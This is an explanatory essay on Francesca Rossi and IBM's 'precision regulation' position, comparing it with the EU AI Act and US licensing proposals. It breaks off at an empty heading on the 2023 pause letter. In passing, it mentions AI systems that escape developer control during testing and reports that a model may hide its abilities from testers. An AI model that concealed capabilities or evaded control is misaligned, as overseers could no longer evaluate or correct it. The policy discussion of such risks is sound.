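# Francesca Rossi on AI regulation and IBM's "precision regulation" position

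## What is "precision regulation", and what is Rossi's part in it?

Precision regulation is IBM's name for rules that vary with how people use an AI system and what harm that use could do, instead of one set of rules for all AI. IBM set out this approach for AI in a January 2020 paper, and its executives were still making similar arguments in 2026. Much of the argument relies on the "use case", which means particular people using a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Francesca Rossi leads IBM's work on responsible AI and favours rules of this kind, but she did not write the 2020 paper, and her own remarks on regulation differ in emphasis from the company's.

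Rossi is a computer scientist. Her staff profile, IBM Research's *Francesca Rossi*, lists fields including constraint reasoning (finding solutions that satisfy a set of conditions), computational social choice (combining many people's preferences into one decision) and value alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values). She was a professor at the University of Padua in Italy for 20 years, then spent a year's leave at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute. In IBM's *Francesca Rossi*, she says that conversations there with scholars from other disciplines led her to think about the ethics of her own. She moved to IBM in 2015. A 2026 biography, SNF Nostos' *Francesca Rossi*, gives her current title as IBM Global Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance. She is also an IBM Fellow.

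### The January 2020 paper

IBM published *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* on 21 January 2020. It was written by Ryan Hagemann in Washington and Jean-Marc Leclerc in Brussels, the two directors of the IBM Policy Lab, which the company had set up to write policy proposals. IBM had already called for precision regulation of facial recognition and illegal online content, as IBM (2020) noted the day after publication, when it formally launched the lab at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The White House had issued guidelines on AI regulation earlier that month, and the European Commission was preparing a white paper. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had also called for AI rules the day before IBM's release, according to VentureBeat.

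Hagemann and Leclerc think no single set of rules would fit every use of AI, because so many industries use it in such different ways. They want a company's duties to grow with the risk of each application, and they base their scheme on three pillars. The first is accountability, which should match both the risk of the application and the company's role in it. The second is transparency, which means that people can learn where a system is in use, what its operator uses it for and why it reaches its results. The third is fairness and security, which call for bias tests before release and, where appropriate, again during use.

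A company can be a provider, an owner or both. A provider contributes research, tools or programming interfaces that let a customer's software use an AI system. An owner trains, manages, operates or controls the model that goes into commercial use. Hagemann and Leclerc would place responsibility with whoever is better able to prevent the harm in a given setting. They found support in the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, which treat research and development separately from deployment.

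Every provider and owner would start with a rough assessment of how much harm the system could do. The assessment weighs the intended use, the level of automation (how much of the work a human still does) and how heavily the end user relies on the output. Five duties follow, heavier or lighter with the risk:

1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official, who answers for internal guidance and compliance, for instance through an ethics board.
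2. Fit the assessment to the risk. A cursory look will do for some low-risk systems. A high-risk use needs a detailed written assessment that auditors can examine and that the company keeps for a minimum period.
3. Disclose the AI. The company makes the system's purpose clear to consumers and businesses, without giving up source code or trade secrets. Benign uses may need no such notice.
4. Explain the AI. Where a system's recommendations could matter a great deal to individuals, they should be able to learn how and why it arrived at them. For this the company keeps audit trails of its input and training data.
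5. Test for bias, robustness and security, both before sale or deployment and afterwards, and repair what the tests turn up.

Hagemann and Leclerc mostly want help from governments. Standards bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States and CENELEC in Europe would bring companies and other interested parties together to agree on definitions and benchmarks. Public money would support testbeds, controlled environments where researchers, companies and affected communities work out how to measure qualities like accuracy and fairness. Governments would also reward firms that voluntarily certify to recognised standards. Hagemann and Leclerc suggest a "safe harbor", a degree of protection from liability that would depend on whether and how a firm certifies.

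It is unclear how much of this IBM wanted in binding law. Hagemann and Leclerc argue that principles alone are no longer enough, and they want disclosure to be required, at least for sensitive uses. They are more cautious about regulating bias testing, which they write companies can do well by following shared standards, without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". Existing anti-discrimination law would still apply, whether a human or a machine made the decision.

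### One model, two uses

Suppose an employer rents a language model and uses it to summarise notes from staff meetings and to rank job applicants.

The intended uses carry different risks. A bad meeting summary wastes a few minutes of someone's time or causes them to forget a task. A bad ranking of job applications can keep a person from getting a job, and if the model has picked up a pattern from past hiring, it can do the same to a whole group of people. The level of automation also differs. Someone who attended the meeting reads the summary and can correct it, whereas the ranking may determine which applications a human ever opens. Reliance differs too, because the attendee can check the summary against their memory of the meeting, while a recruiter with five hundred applications and one afternoon has very little to check the ranking against.

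So the summariser would get the cursory appraisal and perhaps no disclosure. The ranking tool, though it uses the same model, would need a detailed assessment on file, notice to the people it affects, an explanation of its results, and bias tests before and during use. IBM Promontory's *AI Governance and Risk Management*, a March 2026 guide from IBM's advisory arm, advises banks to "govern by use case, not by model". It gives a similar example of one model that summarises internal documents and also helps decide who gets credit.

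The method needs care because the way people use a system can change even when the software doesn't. If the meetings in the example are interview panels, and a manager who missed them relies on the summaries, the harmless use has become part of a hiring decision. Hagemann and Leclerc want owners to monitor or retest many models after release, but they do not say when a change in use requires a company to repeat the risk assessment.

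### The poll

Hagemann and Leclerc opened their paper by reporting that 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred precision regulation, while fewer than 10% in either region supported "broad regulation". The numbers come from Morning Consult's *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020), a poll that IBM commissioned. Morning Consult surveyed 3,259 adults online between 8 and 13 January 2020 in the United States, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, then still in the EU. It put the margin of error at three percentage points for the American results and two for the European ones.

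The headline figure is good evidence that few people want to ban whole technologies, but poor evidence that they prefer IBM's kind of regulation to other kinds. Respondents chose which of two descriptions was closer to their own view. Precision regulation was described as an approach that "carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology", and broad regulation as one that "bans the use of the entire technology". The only other answer was "don't know/not sure", which 31% of Americans and 21% of Europeans gave. Nobody could choose binding rules for all AI systems with stricter ones for some, or any other position short of a ban. The question was also about technology in general, not AI. Hagemann and Leclerc quoted the percentages without the definitions, so a reader of their paper would probably take "broad regulation" to mean general rules for the industry.

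Other questions in the same poll support IBM's position better because they named concrete measures for AI. Assessing a system's potential for harm had the support of 65% of Americans and 74% of Europeans, as did testing for bias and security before and after deployment. Designating an official for trustworthy AI was the least popular of the five measures, with the support of 57% of Americans and 70% of Europeans. Morning Consult did not ask whether the company or an outsider should carry out the assessment.

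### Who checks the company?

That omission matters because the whole scheme depends on the first assessment, which the company makes of its own system. A company can avoid expense by rating its system low-risk. Hagemann and Leclerc ask for auditable records only in high-risk cases, so an employer that rates its ranking tool low-risk leaves an auditor little to examine. They name no authority to review the rating and no penalty for a wrong one. A rejected applicant can still use anti-discrimination law, but only after the harm, and only if she learns that software ranked her. Under the 2020 scheme, whether the employer must tell her depends on the same rating.

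Voluntary standards only partly solve this problem. Certification could bring in an outside examiner, and protection from lawsuits gives firms a real reason to seek it, but a firm that expects to fail can choose not to apply.

IBM replied at the time largely by warning of heavier government regulation. Brody and Carville (2020), in *The next frontier in tech policy*, described the aim as a consensus on rules stricter than industry might write alone and softer than governments might impose. Chris Padilla, then IBM's vice president for government and regulatory affairs, told them that if companies refused or waited, governments would be more likely to react to some event with "prescriptive, top-down regulation". The comparison being made at the time was with Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the personal data of millions of Americans without their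 knowledge. Padilla also thought that compliance with standards could become a selling point and perhaps lower a company's legal liability. These are sensible reasons for a company to join a voluntary scheme, but they don't address what should happen to companies that stay out.

Hagemann, in TechTarget's *IBM's Policy Lab calls for AI regulation*, put more weight on trust, arguing that business customers will be slow to adopt AI they cannot trust, so suppliers have their own motive to test early and regularly. Rossi similarly told Baram (2021), in *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*, that a company should not do something that would damage its clients' trust merely because the law allows it. A supplier's motive to test is strongest when a bad system harms the client. It is weaker in the hiring case, where the client is the employer but the person harmed is an applicant who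 has no contract with either the employer or the supplier.

Rossi gives a fuller argument for company rules in *Interview with Francesca Rossi* (Rafai, 2024). She says regulation is essential, but technology moves much faster than legislatures, so businesses also need internal rules, along with standards, certifications and audits. On this view, self-assessment adds to the law. Her argument gives companies a good reason to assess themselves, but it doesn't justify leaving those assessments unchecked, and she herself calls for audits.

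Another difficulty is that IBM has an interest in where the line between provider and owner falls. IBM sells AI tools to other businesses, and in many such deals it would be the provider and its customer the owner. Hagemann and Leclerc give owners some of the heaviest work: keeping each use within employment, privacy, safety and consumer law, and monitoring the model after release. They argue that duties should go to whoever has control. This is persuasive for the ranking tool, since only the employer knows the job and what its recruiters do with the list. It is much less persuasive for a fault inside the model that the employer can neither see nor repair. Providers, like owners, must still appoint an official, assess and test. IBM also stands to gain from regulation because it sells compliance services. The IBM Promontory guide ends with a list of them, from AI governance training to the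 company's watsonx software.

Language models have since blurred the line between provider and owner. In 2020 Hagemann and Leclerc assigned training to the owner, which suits a bank that buys tools and trains a model on its own records. But the supplier of a modern language model usually trains it before renting it out through an interface, so by the 2020 definitions that supplier is a provider and, arguably, an owner too.

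### Rossi's part

Only Hagemann and Leclerc signed the 2020 paper. IBM did not name Rossi in the paper or the press release, and Padilla and Hagemann spoke for the company in press coverage of the launch. No public evidence shows that Rossi helped draft the paper.

The first duty on the list, an AI ethics official working through an ethics board, still closely resembles Rossi's job. Baram reported that when Rossi arrived in 2015 as AI ethics global leader, she gathered 40 colleagues and eventually established an internal board to guide how IBM develops and deploys AI. IBM also credits her with forming its AI Ethics Board, which she came to co-chair with the chief privacy officer. IBM was recommending that other companies adopt an arrangement she had built at IBM. It is unknown whether the authors consulted her about it.

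Rossi's documented part in IBM's policy writing came later, with foundation models, the large models on which developers build many AI systems. She wrote *A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models* with Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Joshua New of the Policy Lab. In their summary for IBM, *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, they ask for rules that depend on risk and context and are "appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems". They also want policymakers to promote transparency, keep their methods flexible, distinguish between business models and study emerging risks. Here Rossi did put her name to IBM's position, including its emphasis on deployers, which suits a company that supplies models. In February 2024 she and Montgomery were also the executive sponsors of *Foundation models*, a paper by the IBM AI Ethics Board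 on the models' opportunities and risks.

Rossi gives the state a larger role than Hagemann and Leclerc did. Her slides, *AI ethics, governance, and regulation*, describe AI regulation as a partnership between public and private bodies and list "hard laws" first under "governments". Companies contribute internal policies and audits. She advises them not to wait for regulation, and to go beyond compliance once it arrives.

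### IBM's position from 2020 to 2026

IBM has kept the same principle but varied how much law it wants. In an appeal that IT-Online carried, the company urged Congress and the administration to enact "smart regulation now". The appeal's first tenet was to regulate AI risk, not algorithms, with closer regulation for high-risk uses such as lending decisions, where bias can do serious damage.

IBM's tone had changed by March 2025. The Trump administration had asked for comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan, and IBM (2025), in a letter that Montgomery signed, recommended "a permissive regulatory regime" that would protect consumers without stifling innovation, but its detailed proposals were more moderate. According to *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, IBM still wanted any legislation to require transparency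 and documentation, and to fill gaps in existing law for high-risk uses "when appropriate". Impact assessments and bias tests would be voluntary. Hagemann and Leclerc had taken a similar position on testing five years earlier, but they had presented their proposal as a way to increase companies' responsibilities.

In May 2026, Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, again argued that AI should be regulated according to its use. In an interview reported in PYMNTS's *IBM CEO Calls for AI Regulation That Protects Innovation* (2026), he called for a "Goldilocks" level of oversight and noted that the rules for banking, healthcare and telecommunications already cover AI in those industries. He argued that regulators there know how to ask whether a firm is using a technology responsibly, and can ask the same about AI. He also accepted that the government may review AI models for national security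 risks, provided the review takes days or weeks, not months. Such a review examines a model before anyone knows all its uses, so Krishna was allowing an exception to the rule that oversight should follow use, even though IBM opposes licences for AI models.

The most recent statement came on 13 October 2026, when Sandip Patel, who heads IBM's business in India and South Asia, praised India's "very smart approach" of regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment (IANS, *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment*, 2026).

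## Why does Rossi want rules for uses of AI, and how does the EU AI Act compare?

Rossi argues for regulating uses of AI because one model can serve purposes with very different stakes, and so need different amounts of oversight. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, mostly takes the same approach and sorts uses into four tiers of risk. But it also puts duties on some models regardless of how people use them. Rossi has publicly explained the tiers and praised the consultations behind the Act. She does not appear to have commented publicly on the model duties, which are the part of the Act that differs most from IBM's position.

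### Rossi's argument

In December 2021 Rossi told Baram that she avoids the phrase "ethical A.I." because "technology is not ethical or unethical, it's the whole ecosystem around it". This claim is more about responsibility than about law, and it doesn't by itself favour rules for uses. Since the ecosystem includes developers as well as researchers, policymakers and consumers, a regulator could also reasonably examine a developer's choice to train a model on skewed data.

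In an undated Techopedia interview, *AI and Ethics*, Rossi said that a system that recommends films and one that recommends a patient's therapy can rest on the same foundation model but carry very different risks. She concluded, "This tells me that regulation should focus on the uses rather than upstream technology." The interview is probably from 2023, since she describes IBM's watsonx platform as a recent release.

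The example is a good argument against regulating each model at a single level of strictness. Rules strict enough to protect the patient would impose pointless costs on the film service, while rules designed for the film viewer would give the patient too little protection. The example is a weaker argument against having any rules for models, since a fault in the shared model can affect both products. Rossi said regulation should "focus" on uses, which leaves room for some rules for the models themselves.

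Her accounts of IBM's own work give better reasons for focusing on how AI is used. In Carnegie Council's February 2022 podcast *Can You Code Gut Feeling?*, she pointed out that a doctor, a nurse, a patient and an auditor may each need a different explanation of the same medical recommendation. A rule that a model must be "explainable" would therefore be hard to apply until someone knows who will read the explanation. Testing for bias is similarly difficult because a model with no field for race or gender may still use a proxy for them. Rossi said that no technical tool can find every such proxy automatically, so somebody has to think about the people the system will affect.

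She also described how IBM's AI Ethics Board reviews proposed deals. A contact person in each business unit looks at them first and passes the riskier ones to the board, which can approve the deal, write limits on use into the contract, or refuse. Rossi gave three possible grounds for refusal: the technology is not good, the use is not good, or the client's values do not match IBM's. IBM's internal practice is therefore broader than a rule about uses alone. It also weakens any claim that only the customer controls the use, because it shows that a supplier can influence what its customers do.

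On the podcast ACM ByteCast in May 2024, Rossi traced most AI risks to the technology's limits, such as the tendency of language models to produce false statements, and to misuse, which for her includes letting a system act alone where a human should supervise it. Rules for uses address misuse directly, but address technical limits only indirectly, by requiring the business to check for them in each setting.

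Rossi also wants companies to look beyond the law. In 2021 she advised them to put clients' trust above what the law permits, and on the podcast she argued that IBM should apply the same principles and risk assessments everywhere, whether or not local law requires them. Use-based law would then be a minimum. It is needed because some companies ignore her advice, and those that already follow it have little to fear from the law.

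### The harms she thinks people underrate

In October 2026, Covato (2026) asked Rossi in *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA* which existing risks governments, companies and citizens underestimate. She named three. The first is that systems that learn from data can reproduce and amplify inequality in employment, credit and healthcare, often in ways that are hard to detect. The second is that people are losing confidence in their ability to establish what is true, which she considers a wider problem than disinformation. The third, which she thought was perhaps the most underrated, is that people who rely on machines too much or too uncritically may become worse at judging, learning and deciding. She added that public debate pays much less attention to training people and redesigning their roles than to how many jobs AI will change.

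Rossi's approach to regulation works best against discrimination, which happens in identifiable decisions, made by identifiable organisations, about people who can complain. The other two harms on her list build up over millions of small uses, so an assessment of each use will tend to miss them. A student who asks a chatbot to summarise one chapter loses almost nothing, and a regulator would rightly call the risk of that use minimal. If the student does it for every chapter for five years, the loss may be serious, even though no single use was risky enough to regulate.

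### The Act's four tiers

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It bans a short list of uses as unacceptable risks, including social scoring, where an organisation rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly for unrelated or disproportionate reasons. High-risk uses, such as deciding who qualifies for a loan, are legal under strict conditions. Limited-risk uses mainly carry a duty to be open. For example, a company that runs a customer-service chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk uses, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties under the Act.

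Under the EU AI Act, an employer who uses one language model to summarise meetings and rank job applicants would face two sets of rules. Ranking applicants is high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list includes tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Summarising meetings is minimal-risk for the employer, although the software's supplier may have to mark the text as AI-generated in a form that other software can detect.

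For the ranking tool, the Act requires a risk management system, controls on the quality of training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and suitable levels of accuracy and security. It assigns most of this work to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer, the business that uses the system, has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign someone competent to oversee the system, and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. A rejected applicant can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

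These rules fill some of the gaps in IBM's 2020 scheme. An employer can no longer avoid scrutiny by deciding that its own ranking tool is low-risk, because the legislature has already classed such tools as high-risk. The Act also covers changes of purpose, which the 2020 paper left open. An employer that starts using a general office assistant to rank applicants can legally become its provider, with all the heavier duties of that role.

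The Act still allows providers some self-assessment. A provider may argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but must document that judgment. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption, so the supplier of the ranking tool could not use it. A tool that summarizes job interviews is a harder case, because its supplier could call the task preparatory.

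Rossi's film and therapy example only partly fits the Act's risk tiers. Film recommendations normally count as minimal-risk. A therapy recommender is high-risk if it qualifies as a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. If the medical device rules don't cover it, it may not count as high-risk, even though the patient's health depends on it.

### What Rossi and IBM have said about the Act

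Rossi summarised the European Commission's April 2021 proposal in her slides for Japan's communications ministry. The slides are undated but describe the Act as still a proposal. Her first point was "Regulating AI applications, not AI itself". She then listed the four risk levels, documentation and human oversight, and the "obligations on providers, users, and other stakeholders". She expected companies to need certification, audits, registration and assessments of whether their systems meet the requirements.

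In her February 2022 conversation with Carnegie Council, Rossi explained that the risk levels came from the Commission, not from the expert group on which she had served. She called the result a "more homogeneous" way to regulate a technology across the EU, like the earlier data protection law, and contrasted it with the scattered state laws of the United States. She was expressing mild approval of having one law for the whole region, not defending where the Commission drew the lines between risk levels.

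Her warmest praise was for the process. She told ACM ByteCast that the Commission had been "very wise" to start with consultations in which people from different fields could give advice. In the same conversation, she described helping policymakers understand the best way to regulate AI, "if there is a need to regulate it", which is more tentative than her wording elsewhere.

Paul Burton, IBM's general manager for Asia-Pacific, put the principle more bluntly when he advised governments in The Jakarta Post's *Regulate AI usage, not development, says IBM* (2024): "Regulate the uses of AI, and regulate the people who deploy it." He told the Taipei Times (2024) much the same a month later, as Taiwan was drafting its own rules. Burton's version would put the burden on deployers, whereas the Act puts most high-risk duties on providers. Rossi endorsed an emphasis on deployers when she co-wrote IBM's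 guide to foundation models, but in her slides she presented duties on both groups without objection.

### Duties that attach to the model

The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. These rules don't depend on how a model is used, so they apply even if every product built on it is harmless. Providers must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

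The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU, for instance to public health or security. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

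Burton's advice not to regulate development would allow few duties of this kind. Still, IBM has not opposed the Act as a whole. Christina Montgomery, Rossi's co-author on the foundation-model guide, welcomed the Act when the European Parliament passed it in March 2024 and praised its risk-based approach. In 2025, IBM also signed the voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers can use the code to show that they meet the Act's duties for models.

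The signature is weak evidence that IBM now favours rules for models, because the duties bind a provider whether or not it signs, and signing makes compliance easier to prove. IBM also has less at stake than some other signatories, since its Granite models are much smaller than the leading laboratories' largest models and probably fall below the systemic-risk threshold.

Rossi's own remarks support placing duties on companies that train AI models, for two reasons. She said in 2024 that many risks come from the limits of the technology, and the company that trained a model is often best placed to measure those limits. Documentation from that company also improves its customers' own assessments, so a modest duty on the company supports rules for uses.

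The other argument concerns harms that don't come from ordinary uses of AI. Rossi told Covato that no country wants systems that escape control or that attackers use for large-scale cyberattacks. Criminals will not file risk assessments, and a risk tier for hiring or credit does not help with a system that escapes its developer's control during testing, before anyone has deployed it. Rossi offered these as areas where rival governments could agree on technical standards and tests, not as reasons for the Act's duties on models. But someone has to run those tests on the model, and waiting until it is put to a use would be too late.

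### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new fixed dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable uses |
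| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the model duties; most openness duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices |

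The delay was partly due to late technical standards. Rossi had told ACM ByteCast in May 2024 that Europe's standards bodies would have to work very fast, because companies would not know how to comply without standards.

Under the new timetable, the Act's strict duties for the uses that can do most harm, the part closest to Rossi's argument, take effect more than two years after its duties for AI models, which fit her argument least. Until December 2027, a job applicant has to rely mainly on data protection law and older laws against discrimination.

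### Are the tiers really about risk?

Some legal scholars accept risk-based regulation but deny that the Act delivers it. Their main complaint is that the Act lists areas and purposes in advance, and treats systems that fall within them as dangerous unless the provider shows otherwise, instead of assessing each system's actual risk. A tool that only finds duplicate files can be classified as high-risk because of the sector where it is used, while a health app that is not a medical device may avoid that classification despite real dangers to patients.

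This objection is close to Rossi's own reasoning. If the setting determines the risk, a list of typical settings can only approximate it. The alternative is for someone to judge each case separately. Under IBM's 2020 scheme, the company with the most to gain from a low rating made that judgment. A public authority could do it instead, but assessing every hiring tool in Europe would be very expensive. The list gives up some accuracy for a classification that outsiders can check. That seems a good trade for hiring and credit, where the stakes are nearly always high. It is a worse trade for minor office tools in a listed sector.

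The critics also say that the list rests on little evidence. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations, which Rossi praised, and conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Consultations can show what people fear and what experts know, but not how often hiring software discriminates. But Rossi's point that such discrimination is hard to detect partly explains why the evidence is scarce. Few people would collect it without logs and bias tests, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems would produce some of it. That is a reason to start with a rough list and revise it, which the Act allows the Commission to do.

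Another complaint is that the Act covers risks but largely leaves out benefits. An opaque neural network may diagnose a disease more accurately than a system whose reasoning a doctor can follow. EU medical device law lets a regulator accept a risk if the benefits outweigh it, but it is unclear whether the Act allows this. Rossi's argument supports weighing risks and benefits for each use. For example, a radiologist who can check the scan may need less explanation than a patient who must choose between treatments.

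These critics and IBM agree most about the model duties. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so nobody can estimate the probability of a particular harm in the usual way, and the amount of computation used in training is a crude substitute. Smaller models can be as capable as larger ones, and France and Germany lobbied over the rules with their own start-ups in mind. These are good reasons to replace the computation threshold with tests of what a model can do, but not to drop the duties, because a cyberattack is no less harmful when its probability is hard to estimate. The Commission has the power to change the threshold.

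### Can risk tiers protect rights?

Rights-based critics object to sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. They argue that risk comes in degrees but a violation of a fundamental right does not, since an employer either discriminated unlawfully or did not. Risk assessment also tends to add up effects over a whole population, which can hide serious harm to a few people.

Suppose recruiters wrongly reject 50 of 1,000 applicants, at the same rate in every group, and a ranking tool wrongly rejects only 40. If 30 of those 40 are among the 60 applicants with a disability, the tool wrongly rejects half of that group, up from one in twenty. An assessment that counted only total errors would approve the tool because it makes fewer of them.

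Rossi's case can withstand much of this objection. She put discrimination first among the underrated harms, and she wants people to examine a system's effects on particular groups, which would expose the problem in the example. The tiers also determine what precautions a company must take beforehand, not whether discrimination is lawful, and the applicant keeps her rights under other EU and national law whichever tier the tool is in.

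The remaining objection is about proof. Someone who suffers discrimination from a system outside the high-risk tier has the same right as the rejected applicant, but that right is very hard to use if the company kept no logs, ran no bias tests and gave no notice. A law that started from rights would give everyone seriously affected by an automated decision some basic entitlements, such as notice and an explanation, and would keep the more demanding duties for the riskiest uses. Rossi's argument is compatible with that, because it concerns how strict the rules should be, not whether people affected by lower-tier systems should have any protection.

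## Should powerful AI models need a licence, or their development be slowed?

Precision regulation applies once someone has a use for an AI model, with rules that depend on how risky that use is. Licensing would apply earlier, because developers would need a government's permission to build or release certain models. IBM opposes licensing. Rossi does not appear to have taken a public position on licensing, but she has argued against pausing AI development, and in November 2026 she called a global slowdown impossible.

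### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. According to Akin Gump (2023), a law firm that summarised the testimony, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. He wanted a US or global agency that could issue licences and "take that license away", Cheddar reported. A third witness, the New York University professor Gary Marcus, preferred a safety review like that of the Food and Drug Administration, the law firm Crowell & Moring noted. His proposal falls between licensing models and regulating their uses, since the agency approves a drug to treat particular conditions.

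In her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), Montgomery argued for precision regulation and compared AI to a wrench. People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or an aeroplane, and the rules for desks and aeroplanes depend on what they are for, not on the wrench. She thought it would be "a serious error" to regulate generative AI apart from its applications.

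A large language model is more like an aeroplane's engine than a wrench, because it becomes part of the product instead of staying in the factory, and it largely determines how well the product works. Aviation authorities certify engines separately from the aircraft that carry them.

When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed the witnesses on the point, Montgomery told him that there should be no new agency for AI and that the law should "potentially" require licences, but only for some types of AI (Axios, 2023). She was in a minority in the room, as several senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

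Her disagreement with Altman was narrow. She resisted making developers get permission, but she did want the law to make them disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. Those duties would apply to developers however the model was used.

Three weeks later, Montgomery (2023) told the senators in written answers, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, that existing agencies with technical expertise should enforce the rules instead. She opposed a private right of action, which would let individuals sue under the new rules. She also wanted federal law to override state laws on similar matters, and thought ordinary common law could handle most questions of liability.

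### IBM's reasons

IBM had dropped the "potentially" by September 2023, when Krishna urged Congress to support open AI innovation instead of a licensing regime. Just before the British government's AI safety summit that November, Nicola Hodson, IBM's chief executive for the UK and Ireland, asked policymakers in *Now is the time for global collaboration on AI* (Hodson, 2023) not to "grant broad exemptions from liability through licensing regimes".

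She worries that a licensed company could answer a lawsuit by pointing to its licence. That is a reason to write the law carefully but a weak reason to reject licences, because a licence need not bring immunity. Drivers, for example, need a licence and are still liable for the accidents they cause. IBM's own 2020 paper raised the same difficulty when it proposed some protection from liability for firms that certify to a standard.

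The argument from openness is more substantial. Hodson wrote that an open AI ecosystem promotes competition, skills and security. IBM's *AI will change the world* adds that collaboration and shared information reveal risks sooner, and that more competition helps companies that lack their own data and computing power. IBM has a commercial stake in this debate because it releases its Granite models openly and sells services around them. OpenAI also had a stake, since in 2023 it was among the few companies that could easily have afforded a licence.

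Rossi shares some of these premises. In October 2023 she gave evidence to an inquiry by Italy's Chamber of Deputies. In her memorandum, *Come supportare un approccio responsabile all’Intelligenza Artificiale* (Rossi, 2023), she again favoured regulating applications. She wanted different duties for those who collect data, train foundation models, adapt them, sell the resulting product and use it. She also asked for support for open-source AI, which lets academics take part in development and small firms build products without training a model. She did not mention licensing, and her views in the memorandum are compatible with either supporting or opposing a licence for a handful of the most capable models.

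### What rules for uses can and cannot do

In the same memorandum, Rossi gave a reason for looking at uses first. She argued that people can properly find and reduce bias only in the more specific models built on a foundation model, because only then do they know the purpose and setting. She is right about bias, since whether a credit tool is unfair depends on who applies for loans and what the bank does with the score.

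Cyberattacks and loss of control can happen before anyone has deployed a model, so supporters of licensing want someone to test models for these dangers first and have the power to refuse a licence.

They also point out that neither a company nor a regulator can take back a model once its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are published, because anyone can keep a copy. A company can switch off a model that it runs only on its own servers. Under use-based rules, a regulator can still fine a bank that misuses its copy of a published model, but can do very little about an anonymous attacker abroad.

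If developers need a licence only to release a model, it comes too late to prevent damage during testing. Requiring one before training would cover that stage, but the regulator would have to judge the company's precautions because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It therefore makes sense that Altman's proposal covered both development and release, though this also gives the agency much more power.

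Enforcement is the most serious practical problem. Il Post's *Cosa vuol dire rallentare le AI* (2026) reports that some people distrust advance testing because a model may hide some of its abilities and testers may overlook those they did not expect. An agency could then license a dangerous model and create false confidence in it. A national licence also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights that anyone can download. Use-based rules handle this better, at least for ordinary businesses, because a country can hold a local bank or hospital responsible for its AI system wherever the model came from.

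Licences could also concentrate the market. A start-up would spend about as much as a large company on tests, lawyers and months of waiting, but with far less revenue to cover it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the point more bluntly on a panel with Rossi in Cannes in February 2024. According to *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (Wodecki, 2024), he accused corporations that develop AI in secret of trying to convince governments of existential risks, and said that tighter rules can protect companies with a vested interest. Meta was giving its own models away at the time, so it also stood to lose from a licence.

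A high threshold addresses part of this complaint, since a firm that builds small models would never need to apply for a licence. But training gets cheaper, so a level of capability that only three companies can reach this year may be within reach of thirty a few years later. If models at that level are dangerous, the agency cannot raise the threshold to exempt the newer companies.

The conflict between licensing and open models is harder to avoid. Monitoring users and being able to withdraw a model are obvious licence conditions, but a developer that has published its weights can do neither. A strict regime would therefore probably end the open release of the most capable models. Outside researchers could no longer examine those models freely, which would reduce the benefit IBM describes, of many people finding faults early. However, finding a fault does not repair the copies that people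 have already downloaded. Rossi's small Italian firms would probably lose less, because a company that wants to search its own documents rarely needs a model near a sensible licensing threshold.

Licences and use-based rules address different problems. Precision regulation cannot stop the release of a model that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and a licence does not help a job applicant rejected by an employer using a safe, licensed model.

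### The bills of December 2026

Congress was considering versions of Altman's idea by the end of 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None was law as of 4 December.

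The bills also depart from Montgomery's 2023 request that existing agencies regulate AI and that federal law displace state law. They would set up a new regulator and leave stronger state laws in place. IBM's more recent position is closer to the bills. In May 2026, Krishna accepted that the government may review models for national security risks if it does so within weeks. Such a review would amount to a licence only if the government could refuse approval.

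One of the three, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would go beyond approving individual models by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This makes the older argument about a slowdown a legal question.

### The 2023 call for a pause

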